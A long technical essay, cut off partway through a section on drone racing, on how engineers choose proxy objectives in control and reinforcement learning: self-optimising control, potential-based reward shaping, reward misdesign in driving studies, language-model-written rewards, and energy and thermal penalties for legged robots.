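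Lotfi Zadeh, who later invented fuzzy logic, objected to the word "optimal" in a 1958 editorial titled "What Is Optimal?". According to a history in Systems, Man & Cybernetics (2015), he complained that his colleagues were making "a fetish of optimality" and trusting systems that were optimal only by definition. Choosing one performance criterion leaves out everything else that affects performance. He thought several scores might suit the problem better than one, though they would be harder to work with. He also thought the most anyone could reasonably expect was a rule that identifies a set of good designs.

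Theorists had proposed quadratic optimal control for holding industrial plants near a steady state. In *Good, bad, or optimal?*, Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971) argued that such control is usually not feasible for this purpose and can have serious defects when it is.

LQR is still defensible against most of these criticisms if engineers claim less for it. Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, a set of notes for a graduate seminar, describes optimal control as a scaffolding for design. An engineer who has to tune several interacting loops would rather adjust two weight matrices than a few dozen gains with no clear relation between them. Under mild conditions on the model, every setting of the weights also gives a stable controller. But the robustness guarantee assumes that the controller knows the full state. When it has to estimate the state from noisy sensors, the optimal policy can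 become extremely fragile to errors in the model. Recht concludes that optimal control gives "a false sense of interpretability and rigor", and that real robustness comes from years of simulation and pilot programmes.

### Choosing what to hold constant

Most of these arguments are about weights, but someone first has to decide which quantity the controller should keep steady. Chemical engineers have a method for this that evaluates each candidate by the true objective.

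A chemical plant has an economic cost $J$, in money per hour, that depends on the operator's settings $u$ and on disturbances $d$ such as the quality of the feedstock. The ideal plant would optimise again after every disturbance. Sigurd Skogestad, a Norwegian chemical engineer, asked in a paper of 2000 on plantwide control whether a much simpler arrangement would do: choose some measured variable, hold it at a constant setpoint, and let ordinary feedback adjust $u$. He judges each candidate variable by its loss,

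$$L(u, d) = J(u, d) - J_{\text{opt}}(d),$$

where $J_{\text{opt}}(d)$ is the lowest cost anyone could have achieved under that disturbance. If the loss stays acceptable over the expected disturbances without any re-optimisation, Skogestad calls the arrangement self-optimising control.

He uses a marathon runner as an illustration. Holding a constant speed is a poor policy on a hilly course, because the right speed changes with the slope. Holding a constant heart rate works better, since the runner then slows down uphill without calculating anything.

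The simplest mathematical example has the cost function $J = (u - d)^2$. The best setting is $u = d$, which makes $J$ zero, so the loss equals $J$. The example assumes that $d$ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and compares two variables the plant could hold constant.

If the operator fixes $u$ at zero, the loss is $d^2$, which averages 1. If instead a sensor measures $u - d$ with an error $n$, and feedback keeps the reading $u - d + n$ at zero, then $u = d - n$ and the loss is $n^2$. With a sensor error of standard deviation 0.2, independent of $d$, the average loss is 0.04. The controller keeps the plant close to its optimum without being given $d$ or the economic cost.

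The advantage depends on the noise being smaller than the disturbance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the average loss is 4, and the operator would do better not to adjust $u$. A weak signal also removes the advantage. If the sensor reads $0.1(u - d) + n$ with the original small noise, holding the reading at zero gives $u - d = -10n$, and the average loss is again 4, even though the sensor responds to the right quantity.

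A less faithful measurement can work better than a more faithful one. Suppose a sensor reads $10u - 5d + n$. Holding this reading at zero gives $u = 0.5d - 0.1n$, which corrects for only half of each disturbance. But the reading is so sensitive to $u$ that the noise barely affects $u$, and the average loss is about 0.25. A good variable to hold constant responds strongly to the command, and its optimal value barely changes with disturbances.

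Many plants are most profitable when some variables are at their limits, such as full cooling or the minimum permitted purity. The engineer first holds those variables at their limits, then uses the loss calculation to choose how to use the remaining degrees of freedom. If a disturbance moves the optimum to a different limit, the choice may have to change.

The method requires a plant model and an explicit economic cost, but only at the design stage. When the plant runs, the controller tracks setpoints like any other. The engineer gains an estimate of how much money the proxy loses.

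### Hints that cancel

In reinforcement learning (RL), the corresponding decision is which hints to add to a sparse reward. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a learner to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they added a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so the learner learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

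The bicycle can earn more reward by circling than by reaching the goal. Suppose the reward is 1 for every metre of approach, with no penalty for moving away, and the goal is 1 km away. Riding straight there earns 1,000. A circle with a radius of 30 m brings the bicycle about 60 m closer on one half of the lap and takes it 60 m further away on the other half, so each lap earns about 60. After 17 laps the total exceeds 1,000, and the bicycle can keep circling forever.

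Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general remedy in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the learner's discount factor. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the bicycle earns 60 on the half of the circle that approaches the goal and loses 60 on the other half. Any loop ends at the potential where it began, so the shaping rewards around it add up to zero whatever route it takes.

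Discounting doesn't spoil the argument. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second, discounted once, contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the two terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel. After $T$ steps the sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero. That leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy, so the shaping cannot change which policy is best. In tasks that end, the designer has to set the potential to zero at every possible ending, since otherwise the first term would favour some endings over others.

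Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward that isn't potential-based changes the optimal policy in at least one task. A designer who knows the task well may still be able to use such a reward safely. The ideal potential is the optimal cost-to-go with its sign reversed.

The guarantee covers only the optimal policy, so it was little help with Singh and colleagues' worm-eating bird. It is still a useful safeguard for most designers and takes little effort to get, but few of the published rewards that researchers have examined have it.

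### How researchers score a drive

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that trained simulated or real cars by RL. At least 13 used shaping rewards, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. They also examined ten publications in detail and corresponded with most of their authors. Eight of the ten used shaping, but none of the eight stated which part of the reward was the objective and which was shaping, or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy. One of these teams did acknowledge that its racing cars missed the fastest line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

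Knox and colleagues tested rewards without any training by comparing the total reward for two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards could be evaluated this way, and seven of those nine scored the trip with the crash higher.

A made-up reward shows how easily that happens. A car gets 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and loses 3 points for a crash. Crashing halfway scores 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked scores 0. Raising the penalty to 20 fixes the order, since the crash now scores −15. But a car that crashes once every 20 km still averages 0, the same as staying parked, and one that crashes once every 25 km scores higher.

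Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the published rewards and compared the results with accident statistics. Even under the most cautious reward, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimate a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 does. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where road safety is the wrong standard.

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties small. Early in training the car crashes constantly, and if the penalty is too large, the learner may find that standing still is its best option and never learn to drive. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues propose starting with a policy that already drives tolerably, or treating the small penalty as temporary shaping and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A penalty chosen to help early learning shouldn't remain in the final specification, but without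 a separate statement of the objective, nobody can tell whether a penalty was chosen for that purpose or reflects the true objective.

Knox and colleagues also asked the teams how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that answered had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or terms until the learned driving looked acceptable. This procedure catches gross failures, and Knox and colleagues found nothing like the circling bicycle in the driving papers. But the designer tests the reward with only one learner, often for shorter runs than the final one, so a stronger optimiser may find a crash that the weaker one missed.

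### Experts and beginners in small worlds

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 RL practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also watched people write rewards in controlled experiments, using a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent counts as fed only if it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is fed. A reward assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

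In the first experiment, which involved no human designers, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards, scored each reward by the true objective, and repeated this with different settings of the learning program. The resulting rankings hardly agreed. Rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Switching between learning algorithms, with a smaller set of 107 rewards, gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. One reward worked well with an algorithm called DDQN, but agents trained on it with another, A2C, learned almost nothing.

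In Singh and colleagues' optimal reward problem, the best reward depends on the learner's limits, so some variation between learners is expected. A reward that suits one learner and fails another is a problem only if somebody reuses it. Researchers do reuse rewards, for instance to compare algorithms, and the comparison then favours whichever algorithm the reward was tuned on. The true objective was the best of the 107 rewards for two of the four algorithms.

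For the second experiment, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people with RL training from four American universities, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus for the best-performing agents. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97% added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true objective alone. The final rewards had the right optimal policy for 83% of participants when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners, where the rest had specified a different task without noticing.

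The most common cause, found in 83% of participants, was ranking the four situations from best to worst and giving each a matching number. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The agent maximises the sum of these numbers over time, so even with this reasonable-looking ranking, it can collect 0.3 per step by standing at the water and drinking forever while staying hungry.

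On a lucky trip to food nine steps away, the agent receives 0.3 per step on the way there (2.7 in total) and 1 per step while it eats for ten steps (10), then becomes thirsty and receives −1 per step on the way back (−9). The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, so the agent does better to stay at the water and go hungry. Only 30% of the participants remarked on how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit each state.

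Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the experts (15 of the 22 they could assess) overfitted their reward to their own algorithm. This figure deserves less weight because experts were counted as overfitting if a reward they had tried and rejected beat their final choice by a set margin on at least one of three standard algorithms, even though their bonus depended only on their own algorithm.

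People without training might do worse, though stating a goal instead of assigning numbers might help them. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this in *Goals vs. Rewards* with 15 members of the public, who watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They specified the behaviour in each video twice, once by ticking the facts that should hold at the end and once by filling in a table of scores.

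Only 17.8% of the goals were correct, against 46.7% of the rewards. Many participants had ticked facts that were true only along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later puts it down. Rewarding an intermediate fact can be harmless, but including it in a goal makes the task impossible. The gap closed in a follow-up with five participants, where the videos showed which facts had stopped being true, and 73% of goals and 67% of rewards were correct. In a second follow-up, 15 participants scored facts without reference to actions, and 67% of goals and 67% of rewards were correct. Participants still strongly preferred goals, and writing the rewards took them about 80% longer.

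These results don't contradict the study of experts. The tasks of Rani and colleagues had six or seven facts, no randomness and no way for the robot to get stuck in a loop. Scoring intermediate facts causes harm when loops are possible, so marking states like exam answers works fairly well in tasks without them.

### Rewards written by language models

Trial and error suits automation because a computer can try far more reward functions in an hour than a person can. Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, established a way to do this with a language model, GPT-4. The model received the simulator's source code and a short task description, and wrote a batch of reward functions as code. Eureka trained a policy on each and scored the policies with a separate measure of success. It then gave GPT-4 the best reward function, with a record of how the value of each term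 had changed during training, and asked for improvements. On 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's reward functions beat those written by human experts 83% of the time, with an average improvement of 52%.

Eureka solves a version of the optimal reward problem in which a language model proposes candidate rewards and a person still supplies the measure of success. Its rewards come from trial and error with a particular learner, so they also risk the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found.

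Later systems changed parts of this loop. REvolve (Rishi Hazra and colleagues, 2025) handles tasks such as driving, which have no agreed formula for success. People compare videos of the trained policies, and their preferences determine which rewards the language model develops further. In R*, also from 2025, a language model revises which terms the reward contains, and a separate optimisation sets their numerical weights.

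## What does "minimise energy" mean on a real robot?

Tuning the weights of a reward, by hand or with a language model, can't help much if one of its terms measures the wrong quantity. A common example is the energy or effort term that designers of legged robots routinely add. They use several different formulas for it, and two of these can rank the same two motions in opposite orders.

### Where the battery's energy goes

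The torque of an electric motor is roughly proportional to the current in its windings. The windings have resistance, so they turn some of the electrical power into heat, called Joule heating, at a rate proportional to the square of the current. The motor also does mechanical work at a rate equal to its torque times its speed. The robot's computer, sensors and motor electronics draw power even when the robot stands still.

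In the formulas below, $\tau_j$ is the torque at joint $j$ and $\dot q_j$ is the joint's speed. The joint's motor has winding resistance $R_j$, torque per ampere $k_j$, and gear ratio $r_j$. The robot has mass $m$ and moves at speed $v$, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity.

| Measure | Formula | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Squared torque | $\sum_j \tau_j^2$ | Differences between motors, mechanical work, idle power |
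| Joule heating, $P_{\text{heat}}$ | $\sum_j \frac{R_j}{r_j^2 k_j^2}\,\tau_j^2$ | Mechanical work, idle power |
| Net mechanical power | $\sum_j \tau_j \dot q_j$ | Heat, idle power, losses in recovering braking energy |
| Positive mechanical power | $\sum_j \max(\tau_j \dot q_j, 0)$ | Heat, idle power, any braking energy the robot recovers |
| Battery power, with full recovery | $P_{\text{idle}} + P_{\text{heat}} + \sum_j \tau_j \dot q_j$ | Distance covered, which motor gets hot |
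| Cost of transport | $\dfrac{P}{mgv}$ | Arrival time, which motor gets hot |

Squared torque is the most familiar of these. Aghili (2022), in *Optimal Control of Legged-Robots Subject to Friction Cone Constraints*, points out that it has no clear physical meaning unless it is weighted for motor resistance and torque constant. This hardly matters if every joint has the same motor and gearbox, because the sum is then proportional to the heat. But many robots have different gearing at different joints. On the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that weighs about 16 kg, the calf motors have an extra gear stage with a ratio of about 1.9. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, measured how much heat the Go2's motors produce. By their figures, holding 10 N·m wastes about 49 W at a hip but only 13 W at a calf, although a plain squared-torque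 penalty is the same for both.

Mechanical power can be totalled in several ways when some joints brake. Suppose one joint delivers 30 W while another absorbs 20 W. The net power is 10 W, the positive power is 30 W, and the sum of absolute values, which some designers use, is 50 W. The right figure depends on what the electronics do with the braking energy. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) assumes that two of its robots recover 30% of the energy when their joints together absorb more power than they deliver, and that a third, ANYmal, recovers none. Ségas and colleagues use the net figure for the Go2 because its braking energy returns to the robot's electrical supply.

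All the mechanical measures are zero when a robot stands still with bent knees, although its motors are producing enough torque to get hot. Squared torque has the opposite fault, because it is almost zero when a motor spins fast against a light load, even though the motor is doing a lot of mechanical work.

Cost of transport is power divided by the product of weight and speed, which lets us compare robots of different sizes. It can also reverse a comparison based on power alone. Vyas (2026), in *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface*, simulated a robot for exploring the Moon. Doubling its speed on hard ground from 0.2 to 0.4 m/s raised its average power from 8.0 to 10.9 W but cut the energy for a walk of about 10 m from 382 to 252 J, because the walk took half as long.

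A published cost of transport is of little use unless the author says which power it was calculated from. Vyas trained a second policy for soft soil. At 0.2 m/s, the mechanical cost of transport was slightly lower on soft soil than on hard ground (0.475 against 0.485), while total energy was higher (409 J against 382 J). The difference in cost of transport is smaller than the spread between runs. The difference in energy is more substantial, because the robot also covered less ground on soft soil, so its energy per metre was about 18% higher. The feet push against soft soil for longer, which increases motor losses that the mechanical measure leaves out.

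Idle power can account for most of a robot's energy use. Bjelonic and colleagues ran a battery test on a 400 m track and found a cost of transport of 1.27 for their newer ANYmal. Electronics accounted for 0.50, the motor drives at rest for 0.24, and walking for the remaining 0.53. An older ANYmal had a total of 1.86. If idle power contributed the same 0.74 to that total, the walking component fell by more than half, but the total fell by only 32%. The newer robot differed in its hardware generation and had a better simulator as well as a new energy reward, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to the reward.

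The designer may also optimise one measure and report another. Zhuang, Wang and Ding (2025), in *Kinodynamic Model Predictive Control for Energy Efficient Locomotion of Legged Robots*, built a one-legged hopping robot with a spring alongside its knee motor. Their controller minimises tracking error plus weighted squared torque, but they judge the result by cost of transport, counting both heat and mechanical power. They report that the spring reduced cost of transport by 38.8% in simulation and energy use by 14.8% in a preliminary hardware test. Squared torque is a sensible choice here because the spring takes load off the motor.

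Another option is to measure the battery's output on the real robot and train on that. *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (Nai, You et al., 2025) describes recording a walking robot's power use, fitting a model to the recordings and using the model as an extra reward. Repeating this process several times cut total power, idle power included, by 20%. A carefully tuned conventional baseline saved 12% at 0.5 m/s and about 5% at higher speeds, even with idle power left out.

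### One kilogram, one metre, one second

The measures differ even for a single block on a track. Suppose a motor must push a 1 kg block 1 m along a frictionless track in exactly 1 s, starting and finishing at rest.

In the motion with the least total squared force, the force at time $t$ is $6 - 12t$, changing steadily from 6 N forwards to 6 N backwards. The block reaches 1.5 m/s halfway, and the motor does $\tfrac12 \times 1 \times 1.5^2 = 1.125$ J of positive work. The motor can instead push with a constant 4 N for half a second, taking the block to 2 m/s, and then brake with 4 N for the other half-second. It can also give a short, hard push, let the block coast at nearly constant speed and stop it just as abruptly.

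| Motion | Squared force over time (N²·s) | Absolute force over time (N·s) | Positive work (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force decreasing from +6 to −6 N | 12 | 3 | 1.125 |
| 4 N forwards, then 4 N backwards | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Push for 0.1 s, coast, brake for 0.1 s | 24.7 | 2.22 | 0.62 |
| Push for 0.01 s, coast, brake for 0.01 s | 204 | 2.02 | 0.51 |

As the push gets shorter, the positive work approaches 0.5 J, the kinetic energy of a block moving at a steady 1 m/s, while the squared force grows without limit. Minimising squared force therefore gives the first motion, while minimising positive work or absolute force gives a motion close to the last one, which would probably break the gearbox. Net work is zero for all four motions because the block starts and ends at rest, so it can't be used to choose between them.

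To choose between them, the designer has to know how much heat the motor produces and how much braking energy it recovers. Let $c$ be the heat, in watts per squared newton, and suppose the motor recovers no braking energy. The first motion, which is gradual, then uses $1.125 + 12c$ joules, and the third, a short push, uses $0.62 + 24.7c$. The short push uses less energy when $c$ is below about 0.04, and the gradual motion uses less when $c$ is above that. If the motor recovers all its braking energy, heat is the only loss, and the first motion uses the least energy for every motor.

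So far idle power makes no difference, because every motion lasts one second. It matters once the designer lets the duration $T$ vary. With full recovery, the cheapest motion of length $T$ uses

$$E(T) = \frac{12c}{T^3} + P_{\text{idle}}\,T .$$

Without idle power, a slower trip always uses less energy. With idle power, the duration that uses the least energy is $T = (36c/P_{\text{idle}})^{1/4}$. For $c = 0.04$, that is 2 s if the idle power is 0.09 W and 1 s if it is 1.44 W. Idle power also has a large influence on which walking speed uses the least energy for a legged robot, but it has little influence on which gait does if an operator fixes the speed.

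### When one hot motor ends the run

Even a perfect measurement of battery energy can be the wrong quantity to minimise, because a motor may overheat before the battery runs out. The Go2 shuts down when any one of its twelve motors reaches about 86 °C. Ségas and colleagues found that a standard Go2, walking at 1 m/s with no load in a 27 °C room, stopped after about two hours because one joint had overheated, although its battery still had charge. A gait that uses little energy in total can concentrate the load on a single motor, so they needed a criterion for the hottest motor instead of the sum over all of them.

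The obvious criterion is temperature, but motors take tens of minutes to warm up. That is too slow to affect a short MPC plan, and also too slow to guide RL, which usually trains walking policies on simulated episodes lasting seconds. A simplified model of one motor shows the difficulty:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - h\,(T - T_{\text{air}}).$$

$T$ is now the motor's temperature, $P$ is the heat it produces, $C$ is its heat capacity and $h$ is the rate at which it loses heat per degree. Ségas and colleagues estimated $C = 421$ J/°C for the Go2. If $h$ is a round 0.5 W/°C, a gait that produces 10 W more heat will eventually make the motor 20 °C hotter, but only half a degree hotter after 20 seconds. The temperature at the end of an episode that short therefore depends mostly on the temperature at its start.

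Rewarding a slow temperature rise doesn't fully solve this, because the same gait heats a cold motor quickly and a motor near its final temperature hardly at all. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy the motor temperatures as inputs and penalises overheating. It starts training episodes with the motors already near the limit to get a useful signal. The robot could walk much longer with a 3 kg load, but it kept to cautious postures even when its motors were cool, which hindered it on steep slopes and stairs. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (Wan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by first training an ordinary walking policy, then a second one that corrects it according to the motors' temperatures. With a 3 kg load, the robot walked for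 over 13 minutes on several kinds of terrain, compared with about 5 minutes using the ordinary policy alone.

### Rewarding a temperature the robot has not reached

Ségas and colleagues left temperature out of the policy's inputs and penalised the temperature at which each motor would settle if the robot kept walking the same way. In the one-motor model, setting the rate of temperature change to zero gives $T_{\infty} = T_{\text{air}} + P/h$. A gait that adds 10 W raises $T_{\infty}$ by 20 °C within a single stride.

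The real calculation has to include heat flowing between neighbouring motors and the body. Ségas and colleagues fitted a model with 22 parameters to two runs of over four hours each on one robot. On 21 other runs, some with a second robot, its average error was below 1 °C. They also had to measure electrical power, because temperatures alone can't determine how much power the robot uses. If the heat capacities, heat flows and heat sources were all twice as large, the temperatures would be the same. A fit to temperatures alone gave an idle power of 18 W, when the true figure was 44 W.

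With the model in hand, a computer can find all the final temperatures by solving 13 linear equations, which takes microseconds. The inputs are squared torque and joint speed, averaged over about one second. The penalty is

$$\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{j=1}^{12} z_j^{20}\right)^{1/20}, \qquad z_j = \max\left(0, \frac{T_{\infty,j} - 40}{40}\right),$$

with temperatures in °C. The high power makes it close to a maximum. For example, suppose eleven motors would settle at 60 °C and one at 80 °C. The penalty is 0.88. If the robot shifts load from the hot motor to the others so that all twelve settle at 62 °C, the average temperature goes up slightly but the penalty drops to 0.55. A true maximum would tell the learner about only one motor at a time, and a penalty on the variance would have a loophole, since a policy could satisfy it by heating the cool motors.

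The model includes cooling by the air that flows past the legs as the robot walks, and this cooling is stronger at higher speeds. If the reward used the robot's measured speed, a policy could lower its predicted temperatures by walking faster than its operator asked. Ségas and colleagues say they used the commanded speed, which the policy cannot change, to prevent reward hacking.

The new thermal penalty made three older reward terms redundant, so Ségas and colleagues dropped them. Their baseline, a version of an established walking method called DreamWaQ, penalised mechanical power at the joints and uneven mechanical power between joints, both stand-ins for heat. It also rewarded keeping the body at a set height, which proved unnecessary because straighter legs need less torque at the calf, so the robot stood tall anyway. The researchers switched on the thermal penalty only after 5,000 rounds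 of training, once the policy could handle the terrain.

### How much of the gain came from cooler motors?

With 5 kg on its back and a commanded speed of 1 m/s, the robot overheated after 19 minutes and 1.1 km when running the baseline. With the new policy, it walked for 174 minutes and 10.0 km, until the battery was empty, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown temperature. Battery power fell from 244 to 142 W, and cost of transport from 1.24 to 0.71. Excluding the idle power of 44 W, the power used for walking fell by about half.

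At 244 W, the baseline would have emptied the same battery in about 101 minutes if it had not overheated first. So avoiding the shutdown accounts for roughly 82 of the 155 extra minutes, and lower power use for the other 73. Total energy was the wrong target for the baseline, but the heat penalty happened to reduce energy use too.

On a factory circuit with stairs and a ramp, this time with no load, the robot overheated after 111 minutes and 25 laps with the baseline. With the new policy, it ran for 193 minutes and 47 laps before the battery ran out.

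The original baseline had little protection against heat, which makes it a weak comparison. Ségas and colleagues also trained a stronger baseline, using the heaviest squared-torque penalty that still let the robot learn to walk on every terrain. In simulation with a 5 kg load and air at 30 °C, the hottest motor would settle at 131 °C under the original baseline, 80 °C under the stronger one and 72 °C under the new policy. An ordinary squared-torque penalty was therefore enough to achieve most of the predicted reduction, and a lighter setting of the thermal penalty did no better than the stronger baseline.

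They ran no endurance test with the stronger baseline, so it isn't clear whether that baseline would have overheated. The 80 °C prediction is below the shutdown temperature, but the new policy's gait was worse on the real robot than in simulation, enough to add 4.6 °C with the load. If the stronger baseline had the same gap, its hottest motor would settle at about 85 °C in a 30 °C room, which leaves almost no margin before shutdown.

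The new policy also followed commands less accurately on stairs. Its velocity error in simulation was 18% to 19% higher than the original baseline's, an increase of about 0.02 to 0.03 m/s at a commanded 0.8 m/s. The stronger baseline had a similar loss of accuracy, which suggests that the cause is lower torque rather than this particular reward. On uphill slopes, however, the new policy ended up about 20% closer to where it should have been.

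Each endurance figure comes from a single run, so the experiments can't show how much the times vary. Room temperature also differed between runs. In the test with the load, it was 22 °C for the baseline and 26 °C for the new policy, which favoured the baseline. The ninefold difference in that test is hard to attribute to chance. Repeat runs would be more useful on the factory circuit, where the new policy's advantage was smaller.

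With a margin of 14 °C, the battery rather than heat now limits how far this robot can walk, so the right proxy has changed. Ségas and colleagues plan to add a reward for electrical power so that the robot can use the spare margin to walk farther.

### A price, a budget or a ranking

Whatever measure of energy designers choose, they also have to decide how to trade it off against the task. They usually subtract a weighted penalty, so that the reward is the task reward minus $w$ times the energy. A weight $w$ that suits one task can be wrong for another. Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, trained a simulated dog with a weight of 0.1. That weight worked when the task was to walk, but when the task was to run, the dog crawled.

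Bjelonic and colleagues make the penalty less sensitive by dividing it by one plus the square of the commanded speed, since a fast gait inevitably uses more power. They also increase its weight gradually during training, because a heavy penalty at the start can stop a robot from learning to walk, as a large crash penalty can stop a car from learning to drive.

A constraint replaces the price with a budget. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, tried this on BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall. Their measure of energy is the sum over the joints of absolute mechanical power. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest task reward $J_R(\pi)$ whose energy $J_E(\pi)$ stays within a budget $b$. It does so by maximising

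$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_E(\pi) - b\big).$$

The number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, has the same role as the weight $w$, but the training program adjusts it. It starts at zero, rises while the policy is over budget and falls when the policy is under budget.

The block on the track shows why a budget can be easier to set than a penalty weight. Suppose the block should arrive as soon as possible without using too much squared force, which is at least $12/T^3$ for a trip of $T$ seconds. A budget of 12 gives a trip of 1 s. To get the same trip from a penalty, the designer has to minimise $T + 12w/T^3$ with a weight of 1/36, which is hard to guess. If the block's mass then doubles, the same weight gives a trip of 1.41 s and the squared force rises to 17, while the same budget keeps the squared force at 12 and gives a trip of 1.59 s.

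Huang and colleagues tried nine penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, and found no satisfactory one. The low weights saved little energy, and the high ones made the robot fall. The policy they started from used about 100 J in a 24-second episode, so when they constrained energy instead of penalising it, they tested budgets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 J. The lowest budget at which the robot still learned to walk steadily in a comparable time was 60 J, or 2.5 W on average. They still had to search, but each budget was a physical quantity, and they knew from the start roughly what range to try.

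On the real robot, the constrained policy used 1.75 W, against 3.91 W for a policy trained with an energy penalty and 9.12 W for a model predictive controller. These are averages over ten runs of ten seconds, and they vary widely, with standard deviations of 0.85, 1.82 and 5.00 W. Huang and colleagues selected runs with similar speeds because the robot didn't follow speed commands accurately. The figures cover only mechanical power, so they don't show how much longer the battery would last. The constrained policy also used less torque at the knee, which suggests that heating fell.

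Peri and colleagues avoid both the price and the budget by ranking the two goals, with the task first. Their method, PEGrad, works on gradients, the lists of numbers that tell a training program how to change a policy's parameters. Let $g_R$ be the gradient for the task and $g_E$ the gradient for energy. PEGrad removes from $g_E$ the part that lies along $g_R$:

$$g_{E\perp} = g_E - \frac{g_R \cdot g_E}{g_R \cdot g_R}\, g_R .$$

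For example, if $g_R = (2, 0)$ and $g_E = (-1, 1)$, adding them gives $(1, 1)$, and the robot makes only half the progress on its task. PEGrad changes the energy gradient to $(0, 1)$. The sum is then $(2, 1)$, so the task progresses at full speed and the robot uses less energy than it would by following $g_R$ alone. PEGrad also shrinks the energy gradient if it is longer than the task gradient. The method protects the task only for small steps, because a gradient describes a policy's performance only close to its current parameters.

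A ranking can save energy only when the robot has several ways of doing the task equally well. If the block must arrive as soon as possible and the designer can choose only $T$, any energy saving delays the block, so PEGrad would save nothing. If the block must instead arrive after exactly 1 s, the force can vary over time in different ways, and PEGrad could reduce the squared force from 16 to 12 without changing the arrival time.

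Walking seems to leave plenty of freedom of this kind. Across ten simulated tasks, robots trained with PEGrad used 64% less energy on average than those trained the ordinary way, with comparable task performance. This comparison favours PEGrad, because the ordinary training mostly had no energy penalty. When compared with training that used energy penalties of various weights, PEGrad found a better combination of energy use and performance in four of the six tasks from one benchmark. In the other two, a well-chosen weight did as well.

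Peri and colleagues measured energy as the sum of absolute torques, reasoning that torque is proportional to current and that mechanical power understates the current when a motor pushes hard without moving. The second point is right, but the current in a motor differs from the current drawn from the battery. The power balance that Ségas and colleagues fitted to the same model of robot has terms for squared torque and mechanical work, but none simply proportional to torque. Doubling the torque of a motionless joint therefore doubles its score under PEGrad but quadruples the power it draws from the battery.

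The measure was good enough to reduce the current that a real Go2 drew while walking. At a commanded 0.5 m/s, the robot drew 5.65 A with PEGrad, 7.04 A with a tuned penalty and 6.46 A with the manufacturer's controller. (The published table gives these figures in milliamperes, which would be far too little for a robot of this size.) PEGrad did slightly worse than the tuned penalty when the robot stood still, and was only about 4% better than the manufacturer's controller on concrete. Peri and colleagues had tuned the penalty for task performance, so a heavier one might have saved more.

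PEGrad handles only the trade-off between energy and the rest of the reward. In early trials without a reward for natural-looking movement, one policy made the robot raise its body as high as it could and take short, rapid steps, and another made it walk on two legs while dragging the other two. For the real robot, Peri and colleagues added a reward for moving like the manufacturer's controller, but they still had to set that reward's weight by hand.

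## What happens when a racing drone no longer has to follow a planned path?

The true objective in drone racing is to fly through a series of gates in a set order in the shortest time. A stopwatch can measure this, so there is no need to define energy. But lap time is hard to optimise directly. Planning the fastest flight takes hours, partly because the computer also has to work out when the drone should reach each gate. For RL, lap time is a very sparse reward.

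*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared three proxies for minimum time on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Only the third does not need a planned path.

### Three substitutes for lap time

Trajectory tracking begins with the calculation that takes hours. An MPC controller then follows the resulting reference trajectory by minimising

$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{N} \Big( \|x_k - x_{\text{ref},k}\|_Q^2 + \|u_k - u_{\text{ref},k}\|_R^2 \Big),$$

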